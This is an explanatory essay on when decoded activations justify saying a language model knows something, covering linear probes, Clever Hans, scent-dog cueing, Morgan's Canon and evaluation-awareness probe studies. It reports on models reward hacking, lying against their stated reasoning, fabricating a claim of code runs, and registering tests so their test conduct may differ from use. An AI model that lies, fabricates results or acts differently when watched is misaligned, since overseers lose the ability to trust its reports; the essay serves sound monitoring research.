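# Standards for crediting a language model with knowledge decoded from its activations

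## What a decoding result is and what people conclude from it

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. To produce these probabilities, the model computes many intermediate numbers, and researchers with access to the model can record all of them. Decoding is the attempt to infer something from those numbers, such as whether a sentence is true, whether the user is a doctor, or whether the model's answer is a lie. A decoder is any procedure that turns the numbers into a statement of that kind.

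Researchers who build decoders often describe their results in mental terms. For instance, *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports "a clear internal signal" that accompanies reward hacking (earning a high score by a shortcut that defeats the point of the task), and probes that detect it. The title goes further than this finding by crediting the models with knowledge. Most of the dispute over decoding is about when such a finding justifies saying that a model knows something.

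### From a text to activations

Nearly all current language models use the transformer design, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) outlines as follows. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each list then passes through many layers, each of which changes it twice. First, an operation called attention brings in information from the tokens to its left. Then a small neural network transforms the list without input from the other lists. In the prompt "New Orleans is in", the list at "Orleans" takes in information from "New", so it can represent the city in Louisiana rather than the one in France. Information never flows from right to left, or from a later layer to an earlier one. The model computes its prediction from the last layer's list at the last token alone,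 so any information that affects the next word has to reach that position by then.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one word position. In a current model the list has thousands of entries, none of them labeled. The hope of finding meaning in these numbers goes back to older, simpler systems that gave each word a single fixed list. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) recounts that in those systems the step from "walk" to "walked" ran parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam", so past tense was, in effect, a direction.

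A model might also represent truth as a direction in its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein respond to the common objection that a program trained only to predict words does not need to represent truth. They argue that a training goal does not determine how a system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains. This makes it a reasonable hypothesis that a model internally distinguishes true sentences from false ones, but it is not evidence that any particular model does.

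### What a linear probe computes

The commonest decoder is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from activations. (The other main kind, the verbaliser, is itself a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in words.) Write the activation as the numbers *a*₁ to *a*_d. A linear probe has one weight *w* for each of them and one constant *b*. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds everything up, and passes the sum through the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

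$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_d a_d + b)}}$$

A sum of 0 gives *p* = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Researchers read *p* as the probability of the label and usually use 0.5 as the cut-off. The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary, a straight line in two dimensions. *p* depends only on which side of that boundary an activation lies and how far it is from the boundary.

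To train the probe, researchers collect sentences whose labels they already know, run each one through the language model and save the activation at a chosen layer and position. A training program computes *p* for every sentence and assigns a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For a true sentence, the penalty is about 0.13 at *p* = 0.88 and about 2.1 at *p* = 0.12. The program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the probe's weights to lower the total penalty, leaving the language model unchanged.

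High accuracy on the training sentences means very little, because a probe with thousands of weights can almost always separate a few hundred activations perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore hold out some sentences from training and test the probe on those.

Accuracy is the share of held-out sentences whose scores fall on the correct side of the cut-off. AUC, the other common measure, doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and a probe gives two true test sentences scores of 0.95 and 0.88 and two false ones 0.73 and 0.62. Both true sentences score higher than both false ones, so the AUC is 1.0, but all four scores are above the cut-off, so the accuracy is only 50%. When one label is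 rare, accuracy can be high even though the AUC is no better than guessing. If 5 transcripts in 100 contain a lie, a detector that always outputs "honest" has an accuracy of 95% and an AUC of 0.5.

Even a sound measurement is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The score can be compared with the result of always guessing the most common label, or with the score of the same probe trained on a randomised copy of the model. Such copies contain a good deal of decodable information. The score also depends on the probe and its dataset, not just the model. A label therefore counts as decodable when a stated decoder predicts it from activations better than a stated baseline does.

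According to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a probing experiment tests whether the activations have features that predict the label, and whether a particular family of functions, trained in a particular way, can extract those features well enough to beat a baseline on held-out examples. Researchers usually start with a broader hypothesis, that the model developed the property for its own use, and then substitute this one because they can test it.

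The substitution matters because an activation comes from a text and may preserve most of it. A probe never sees the text, but a flexible enough probe can recover from a faithful copy whatever it could have learned from the original. Hewitt and Liang compare the situation to photography: nobody credits a camera with having learned to classify images because a neural network can learn to label its photographs. (Their measure of how much the probe contributes by itself, selectivity, compares its accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary ones.)

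### Four sentences about cities

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate probing with an imaginary model whose activations have only two dimensions. With invented figures, the whole procedure can be done by hand. It starts with the activation at the last word of each of four sentences.

| Sentence | Label | Activation (*a*₁, *a*₂) | *a*₁ − *a*₂ | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
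| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (4, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Tokyo is in France | false | (2, 4) | −2 | 0.12 |

When the activations are plotted, the true sentences fall below the diagonal where *a*₁ equals *a*₂, and the false ones fall above it. That diagonal, drawn by eye, gives a probe with weights 1 and −1 and a constant of 0, which is used to calculate the last two columns. If a fifth sentence, "Rome is in Italy", has the activation (3, 2), its weighted sum is 1 and *p* is 0.73, so the probe correctly labels it true.

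So far, a line separates four points, and one new point fell on the correct side of it. A coin flip would label the fifth sentence correctly half the time, so the label does not yet count as decodable. Suppose somebody then tests the probe on 200 more sentences of the same form, half of them false, and it gets 190 right. This shows only that the probe can decode the label for sentences of the form "city is in country", with 95% accuracy against a baseline of 50%.

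The value 0.73 is not the model's confidence that Rome is in Italy. Doubling both weights raises it to 0.88, but the diagonal stays where it was and every sentence keeps its label. The model has not changed, so the increase comes only from the choice of weights.

### Five claims

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, write of cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was undergoing an evaluation. A phrase like that bundles several claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

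1. The label is decodable.
2. What the decoder picks up is the claimed property, and not a correlated property that gives the same or nearly the same labels on the test set.
3. The model uses it, in the sense that later computation depends on it.
4. The model holds it even when its output does not express it.
5. It counts as belief or knowledge.

The imaginary model shows how any of these can hold while the next one fails.

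A probe that seems to decode truth may be decoding something that correlates with it. "Paris" and "France" often appear together in print, but "Paris" and "Japan" do not. A probe that detects this association would do as well on the city sentences as one that detects truth. Negated sentences can distinguish the two. "Paris is not in France" is false, though its names often appear together. If its activation is (4, 1), the probe wrongly gives it 0.95. If the activation for "Paris is not in Japan" is (1, 4), the probe gives that true sentence 0.05. The 200 test sentences could not have exposed this problem because none of them contained "not".

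An activation can encode whether a sentence is true without the model using that information to answer. Suppose the probe passes the negation test and every other test like it, but when someone asks the model whether the sentence is true, later layers add the two numbers and ignore the difference between them to produce a YES or a NO. "Paris is in France", at (3, 1), adds up to 4. If an experimenter overwrites the activation with (1, 3), the probe's output falls from 0.88 to 0.12, but the total is still 4, so the answer doesn't change. Something similar can happen in real models. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) removed truth directions from four models, which weakened the effect of a role-play instruction on their answers by at most 13%.

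If the later layers now subtract *a*₂ from *a*₁, the model answers YES whenever *a*₁ exceeds *a*₂. Overwriting (3, 1) with (1, 3) flips the answer, which is good evidence that the model uses the activation. When told to lie about Paris, the model answers NO. The instruction may have shifted the activation itself to (1, 3), in which case the probe's output has changed along with the answer and the activation no longer encodes the truth for the probe to detect. Or the activation may still be (3, 1), with the instruction reversing the answer in a later layer. The model holds something it does not express only in the second case. Experiments on honest answers cannot distinguish the two cases, because the truth and the output agree in an honest answer.

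Even if the activation stays at (3, 1) during the lie, which suggests the model is holding information back, the probe may not be decoding a belief. The sentence "Paris is in France and Tokyo is in Japan" might land at (4, 1), which would give it a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for either half alone. But a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Scaling the weights up or down can't fix this, because it preserves the order of the scores. The probe would still be useful for catching lies about Paris. Whether what it decodes counts as a belief depends on one's account of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

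The list runs from modest to ambitious conclusions, but a more ambitious one can be true when a more modest one is false. If the activation stayed at (3, 1) during a lie while the later layers only ever added, the model would hold the truth without expressing or using it. A lie detector could work on such a model, but an explanation of why the model lied could not start from the direction the detector reads.

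### Why the inference matters in 2026

Economists can infer a person's beliefs without examining the brain, by offering bets or by paying for forecasts under a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein note that neither method works on a language model, which cannot receive money and may not be motivated by it. Researchers instead have complete access to the model's activations.

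Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing the steps down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic treats this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect activations directly sooner. Developers want such monitors to detect deception and to show when a model registers that it is being tested, because good conduct in a test is weak evidence about conduct elsewhere if the model can tell the difference.

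The resulting figures now appear in safety documents, and a single figure can combine most of the inferences in the chain. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that 43% of audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The scores come from a judge that reviews the output of interpretability tools, and a 6 means that this output connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The 43% is therefore a claim about both identity and use, and the count alone doesn't support either.

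It is doubtful that current tools are reliable enough to support such conclusions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 models whose answers contradict the beliefs shown in their written reasoning, and tested several lie detectors on them. Detectors that worked on an ordinary model prompted to lie, including two activation probes, performed much worse on these models. The researchers concluded that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

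Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case that looks more persuasive. An early version of the model, working in a coding session where it could not run code, wrote that one of its two game strategies won decisively "in my runs". A verbaliser applied to the activations at those words described an invented experiment, and Anthropic filed the episode under fabrications that the model "internally knows" about. The description was correct, but a careful reader could have written it from the transcript alone, which shows that no run took place. Psychologists met the same difficulty with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the posture of the people asking the questions.

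## How animal researchers rule out cueing and simpler explanations

Clever Hans is the standard example of cueing, in which the experimenter's materials or conduct supply the answer that people credit to the subject. The details matter because the first group of experts to look for cueing missed it.

### What the 1904 commission checked and missed

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching a horse named Hans to answer questions by tapping its hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst (1911) reports that Hans seemed to add, read, spell, tell the date and name musical notes. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made a trick with secret signals look unlikely.

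In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to find out whether tricks were involved. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand, while the circus manager watched his overall behaviour. Nobody saw a signal. Their report ruled out tricks, and also unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many readers took this to mean that Hans could think, although the commission had not said so.

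The commission looked for signals to Hans, but it could also have asked him questions whose answers nobody present knew. It came close in five trials. Schillings, who had learned to question Hans, gave the horse a number while von Osten was indoors. Schillings then left, and von Osten came back and asked Hans to do a calculation with the number, without knowing what it was. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. The commission partly blamed a misunderstanding, since Schillings had twice told the horse to repeat the number. Pfungst later suggested that the bystanders still had the number in mind and that Hans got it from one of them.

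### Pfungst's experiments

That autumn Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated each problem after learning the answer. Because the two conditions alternated, fatigue and unfamiliar surroundings could not explain why Hans failed when the questioners didn't know the answer.

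| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst attributed the few correct answers in the right-hand column to chance. Hans had a habit of tapping three, so a correct three was weak evidence that he knew the answer. In a separate test of calendar dates he got 4 of 14 right, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four answers.

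These trials showed that Hans needed something from the people around him, but not what it was. Pfungst therefore fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 89% right in the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and only 2 of the 35 in which he could not. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans had strained to look past them. In 39 of those 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had managed to, and Hans got 72% of them right. Von Osten counted such doubtful trials as trials without sight. By that count, Hans would have answered about half the questions correctly while unable to see anyone, and would have seemed not to need visual cues.

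Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, a person leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the person's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Observers timed both the person and the horse with stopwatches and confirmed that the jerk usually came before Hans stopped, although von Osten's movements were so small that his timings were less clear.

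Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the 20th tap, Hans tapped 20 times. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but straightened up at 14, Hans tapped 14 times. Pfungst then played the horse's role in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people, one at a time, concentrated on numbers. None of them knew what he was looking for, yet 23 gave the same kind of involuntary signal. Von Osten could therefore have supplied every answer without meaning to deceive anyone.

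### Dogs, handlers and red paper

A century later, the same problem appeared in police work. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested 18 teams, each with a handler and a dog trained to find drugs, explosives or both. The teams searched a church that was unlikely ever to have contained drugs or explosives, according to UC Davis (2011), the researchers' university. The researchers told the handlers that each of four rooms might hold up to three target scents, and that red paper marked a scent in two of the rooms.

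None of the rooms contained a target scent, so every alert was an error. One room had red paper, one had hidden sausage and tennis balls to attract the dogs, one had paper in the same place as the sausage and balls, and one had neither. Each team searched every room twice, for a total of 144 searches.

The handlers reported 225 alerts. According to Erowid's *False Alerts*, an article on a drug-information website, only 21 of the 144 searches ended without an alert. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and the paper affected where they reported alerts more than the food and toys did.

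The average number of alerts, however, did not differ between the four rooms, probably because the handlers expected scents in all of them. The experiment is good evidence that belief affects where a team alerts, but it had no condition in which handlers expected no scent, so it doesn't establish how many of the 225 errors came from belief.

It is also unclear whether the dogs or the handlers made the errors. A handler might have slowed down near the paper, and the dog might have responded to that, as Hans would have. Or the dog might have shown passing interest that the handler then reported as an alert. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) reserves the word "cueing" for signals that induce the dog's trained response, and distinguishes it from claiming an alert that never occurred. Anyone who wants to know what the dog detected needs to know which of these happened.

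A follow-up found a smaller role for the handler. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search*, had 59 teams search three areas, the last of which had no target. They told about half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area had none. Knowing this changed how some teams searched, but not how often they gave false alerts. In a later survey, though, the informed handlers reported expecting a scent in the last area about as much as the others did. If the information did not change what the handlers believed, the result is not evidence that handlers' beliefs have no effect on false alerts.

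### Blinding and transfer tests

Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, concludes from the story of Hans that a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. Some researchers report that they looked straight ahead and gave the animal no feedback, but Beran does not accept this as a control. Hans's questioners could have said the same in good faith.

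Researchers can prevent cueing by hiding the experimenter from the animal. The psychologist Harry Harlow's test apparatus for monkeys, in use since the 1930s, let the experimenter see the monkey without being seen. Computers can also present the problems. As a student, Beran rewarded chimpanzees for correct answers on a computer task, but was told never to look at the screen while the chimpanzees worked. Researchers can also divide the work, so that one person prepares the trial without seeing the response and another records the response without knowing what it should be. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, a 2026 study of explosives dogs, neither the handler nor the chief operator knew which box held the target. The handler turned away until a light showed whether the dog was right.

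Blinding only works against cues that come from people. The editorial *Working Dogs* recounts how Guest and colleagues investigated a sudden drop in the performance of dogs that detect disease from urine. They traced the drop to dipsticks, which had been in some training samples but not others. This difference had helped the dogs choose, and they could have used it even if everyone in the room had been blind to the answers.

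A transfer test can expose this kind of cue. The researcher keeps the property of interest but changes the materials that might go with it, for instance by using samples from another clinic that handles them differently. New samples from the same procedure are not enough, and the 200 extra city sentences in the earlier example had the same weakness.

Researchers can also design tests so that cues don't reveal the answer. In an Oregon certification test that Ensminger and Papet describe, the people who hid the drugs wore gloves and walked to many other places, so that a dog could not find the drugs by following human scent. Ensminger and Papet also want training and testing to include searches with nothing to find, because otherwise a dog that alerts every time would look perfect.

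### When one success cannot decide

An animal can also find the answer without being cued, but in a simpler way than the researchers suppose. The usual simpler explanation is associative learning, in which experience strengthens or weakens a link between events, or between an action and its results. A cat that opens a puzzle box may have hit the latch by accident and then repeated whatever movement preceded the food, without understanding how the latch works.

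An experiment can distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different results. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 talk. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a second shape pushed it up, and in another a third shape pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either the second or the third shape, nearly all chose the one that had helped. The researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

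In 2012 a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. Perhaps the infants just liked bouncing. Both explanations predicted the same choice in the original experiment, so Scarf's group varied the bounce.

| When the climber bounced | Prediction if infants like helping | Prediction if infants like bouncing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when helped | helper | helper | helper |
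| Only when hindered | helper | hinderer | hinderer |
| Both times | helper | no preference | no preference |

The lead researcher on the 2007 study replied with experiments suggesting that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper, so the original effect may not exist.

Competing explanations are harder to separate when their supporters can adjust them to fit every result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* traces such a dispute over whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. A chimpanzee that avoids food when a stronger rival is facing it may judge that the rival can see the food, or it may have learned a rule such as "leave food alone when a rival's face points at it". Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who study primates,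 argue that attributing mental states explains many experiments at once, while the alternative needs a new rule for each. The philosophers Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers add that supporters of the alternative supply these rules only after seeing the results. Those who think chimpanzees attribute mental states have some freedom too, because researchers have often blamed a negative result on an unnatural task.

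A better test would use a situation where the animal has had no chance to learn a rule about others. Suppose a chimpanzee tries on two visors that look equally dark from outside. It can see through the one with the red rim but not the one with the blue rim. It then competes for food with a rival who is wearing one of them. If the chimpanzee attributes sight to others, it should be more cautious when the rival wears the red-rimmed visor. A rule learned from watching other chimpanzees' faces would not lead it to treat the colours differently. Supporters of the learned-rule explanation could still invent a rule afterwards that fits the result, so both sides should write down their predictions first.

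An animal's mistakes can reveal more than its successes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal by Alex Taylor and colleagues that researchers look for the whole pattern of errors, limits and biases that a mental process would produce. Hans's mistakes suggested that he wasn't doing arithmetic. In the first half of Pfungst's own trials as questioner, Hans got two right 92% of the time but one only 49% of the time. One should be the easiest number for a horse that counts, but a horse that waits for a signal will get it wrong whenever the questioner reacts too slowly to stop the second tap. In the second half, Hans got one right 92% of the time, which Pfungst attributed to his own practice rather than the horse's.

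### Morgan's Canon

Many animal researchers follow a principle from the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. When several explanations of a behaviour are plausible, they choose the one that appeals to "lower" rather than "higher" mental faculties. For example, they prefer association to reasoning as an explanation when both fit the data.

Some such caution is reasonable because people attribute minds very freely. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and almost everyone described the shapes as fighting or chasing one another. Associative learning is also widespread among animals, so it is a reasonable first guess about any particular animal. Morgan himself argued from evolution rather than simplicity. On Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich's reading, he held that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and so should be rarer.

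The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that simplicity has no general connection with truth. It supports a hypothesis only given background assumptions about the particular case, and different kinds of simplicity can favour different answers. For example, if humans and chimpanzees solve a problem in the same way, a faculty inherited from their common ancestor may be the simplest evolutionary explanation, even though the faculty is a "higher" one. Fitzpatrick adds that researchers often have no clear way to decide which of two processes is lower, and he rejects any blanket preference for lower explanations. The argument that association is the likelier explanation because it is common also risks circularity, since association will look common if researchers credit it whenever the evidence is ambiguous.

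Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss question where the burden of proof should lie. In a statistical test, the null hypothesis that a variable has no effect gets special treatment because of how the test works, but the claim that an animal lacks an ability is a substantive claim about the world and needs its own support. Denying an animal an ability it has is as much an error as crediting it with one it lacks.

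Another bias, which Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation," is measuring animals against an exaggerated picture of human intelligence. People could judge language models the same way. For example, they might count it against a model that it overrates the probability of conjunctions, though people often make the same mistake.

These objections succeed against the canon as a general rule for choosing between explanations, but they don't weaken the case for testing a specific rival explanation. Pfungst didn't need to argue that reading posture is a lower faculty than arithmetic, because his experiments showed which one the horse was using.

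Sometimes people have to act before anyone has run the decisive test. Jonathan Birch argues that when research on animals will guide policy, the cost of each possible error should affect how much evidence is enough. His rule is to accept that a species has a mental state, for the purposes of a policy, if accepting it has the better expected consequences for welfare. A simple version can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the animals can suffer, *c* the cost of protecting them if they can't, and *m* the cost of failing to protect them if they can. Protection has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*c* is less than *pm*, which means:

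$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If *m* is nine times *c*, a probability above 10% is enough. Researchers disagree about how much evidence to require in practice. Birch proposed treating a whole order of animals as sentient (able to feel) if one of its species shows one credible indicator of sentience. Michael Woodruff thought this standard was too weak, while Rachael Brown thought it was too strict for cases where several weak signs all suggest sentience.

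Birch's argument also applies to decoders, but it concerns what to do and does not change *p*. A developer might sensibly have a person review every transcript that a probe gives a 10% chance of containing a lie, but that would not justify reporting that the model was lying.

### How an experimenter can supply the answer in decoding

In a decoding study, the answer can come from the experimenter by way of the prompt, the labels or the choice of results.

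The prompt can cue the model. Suppose a researcher collects lies by telling a model to lie and honest answers by telling it to be honest. Attention carries information from the instruction into the activations at the answer, so a probe that separates the two sets may only be detecting the instruction. In that case, the wording is a cue, as von Osten's head movements were for Clever Hans, although anyone can inspect the wording afterwards.

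The labels used to train a probe can teach it the task. The horse Clever Hans learned to watch his questioners because correct answers earned him bread and carrots. Training similarly rewards a probe for using any difference between the sentences with one label and those with the other, and a difference in length works as well as a difference in truth. The resulting skill may belong to the probe rather than the model, so researchers use control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

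The experimenter can also select layers and examples after seeing the results. Suppose a researcher tests 200 probes, one for each combination of 40 layers and 5 word positions, on 100 sentences, half of them true. If none of the probes has learned anything, each will score about 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the best of 200 independent probes would typically reach about 64%. Probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the best layer's score would still be partly luck. Dropping awkward sentences after seeing the results has a similar effect. The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of sentences and report the accuracy on another. Some animal researchers go further and publish their methods and planned analyses before they collect any data.

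Unlike Hans, a frozen model (one whose weights no longer change) cannot observe the person who trains the probe. The same text produces the same activations whatever the researcher hopes to find, so hiding the researcher from the model would achieve nothing. Blinding is still useful wherever people make judgements, because someone who writes the prompts, assigns the labels or decides whether a verbaliser's description is correct may see what they expect, as the dog handlers did.

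A frozen model also allows controls that are hard to achieve with a horse. Researchers can repeat a trial with only one word changed, and the model won't tire or learn from the last attempt. They can also test a simpler explanation by itself, using a text-only baseline that predicts the same label from the text without the activations. Pfungst could do something comparable only by taking the horse's place himself. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the model worked out the label, although the model may have done so.

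In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn against both crediting an ability that is absent and missing one that is present. They illustrate the first error with Clever Hans and the second with a test of dogs. The dogs seemed unable to keep track of a reward that an experimenter moved inside a container, but later work showed that the container itself distracted them. Similarly, a language model may fail at sums with large numbers because of how it splits the digits into tokens. Voudouris and colleagues recommend varying the test conditions to find the source of a failure, and ruling out alternative explanations before crediting a success.

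Mitchell offers six principles. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, design control experiments to test for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour, and vary the test items. They should also investigate the mechanism, distinguish what a system can do from how it performs on a particular task, and study failures, including their own negative results. Mitchell considers control experiments perhaps the most important principle and finds that AI researchers largely neglect them. Her group asked models to solve visual puzzles and state the rule they had used. When models solved a puzzle correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

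Most of this advice concerns systems that give their own answers. In a probing study the probe gives the answers, so a failure could come from either the model or the probe. If a truth probe does badly on negated sentences, the model may not represent whether they are true, or the probe may have learned something other than truth from its training sentences. Training a second probe on a set that includes negated sentences can help distinguish these explanations. If it succeeds on new sentences, with and without "not", and clearly beats a text-only baseline, the failure probably came from the first probe.

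## When the prompt or the question supplies the answer

To find out whether a model detects that it is being tested, researchers write or collect prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use, then compare the model's activations on the two sets. A decoder can pick up any difference between the sets.

### The difference-of-means method

Many of these studies use a method simpler than the trained probe described earlier. The researcher runs the model on prompts that announce a test and averages the activations at one layer, then does the same for prompts that suggest ordinary use, or "deployment". Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction. If the two averages were (5, 2) and (3, 1), the direction would be (2, 1), and a new activation (*a*₁, *a*₂) would score 2*a*₁ + *a*₂. The AUC of these scores on other prompts measures how well the direction separates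 test prompts from deployment prompts.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reported that probes for distinguishing test prompts from deployment prompts in one large model also worked on real prompts of both kinds. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters and found better separation in larger ones. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found the opposite in the Gemma 2 family, where the best AUC fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Both of these later studies treated the score as a property of the model.

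Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much of the score comes from the prompt. The experiment used six framings that describe an evaluation and six that describe deployment, all with identical task text. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 directions per model. Noël scored every direction on the same 400 test items that the two earlier studies used. The score is the distance of the AUC from 0.5 at the best layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUC of 0.7, or 0.3 if the direction points the other way.

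The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the 36 pairs. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| How the prompt describes deployment | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
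| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

All three rows use the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that supervisors are watching. A researcher who contrasted it with the agent would conclude that larger models are more aware of tests, but one who contrasted it with the private chat would conclude that they are less aware. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative.

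Four points can easily produce a strong correlation by chance. Noël therefore split the test items in half and calculated each pair's trend on both halves. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples, so the trends are not due to the choice of test items, though they could still be due to the choice of these four models. Two other model families, with six and four sizes, also gave both positive and negative correlations, most of them positive (67% and 83%).

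One could also object that the 36 pairs are more varied than those researchers would actually write. Noël replies that the correlations from both earlier studies fall within the range for the 36 pairs. This is weak support, because that range runs from −0.99 to +0.94 and would include almost any result. A stronger reply is that all three descriptions in the table describe deployment reasonably, and the method gives no reason to prefer one.

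The directions also depend on the framing. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical and 0 for perpendicular. Directions built from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the task texts had a similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first figure is so high partly because the task text is identical in both framings. Most of it therefore cancels in the subtraction, and a single task text already gives nearly the full direction. In Manek's prompts, whose wording varies more, the similarity between halves was 0.93.

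### Why more test items do not help

Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, deals with scores that depend on the experimenter's choices. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains, researchers use it to estimate how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others they consider equally acceptable. They do this by dividing the variance of the scores among its sources. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance.

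A prompt that raises every model's score by the same amount does no harm to a ranking. The harm comes from interaction, when one prompt favours one model and another prompt favours a different one. The generalizability coefficient measures how reliable a ranking is, from 0 to 1:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \sigma^2_{mp}/k + \sigma^2_{mi}/n + \sigma^2_{res}/kn}$$

σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘₚ is the interaction of model and prompt, σ²ₘᵢ is the interaction of model and test items, and σ²ᵣₑₛ is the remaining variance. The study uses *k* pairs of framings and *n* blocks of 100 test items. Using more pairs shrinks only the terms divided by *k*, and using more items shrinks only those divided by *n*.

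Noël's results imply that the first three variances are in a ratio of about 1 to 46.6 to 3.4. If the residual is left out, a design with one pair of framings and one block of items gives 1 / (1 + 46.6 + 3.4), or about 0.020. Other designs give the following values.

| Pairs of framings | Test items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.15 |
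| 100 | 400 | 0.43 |

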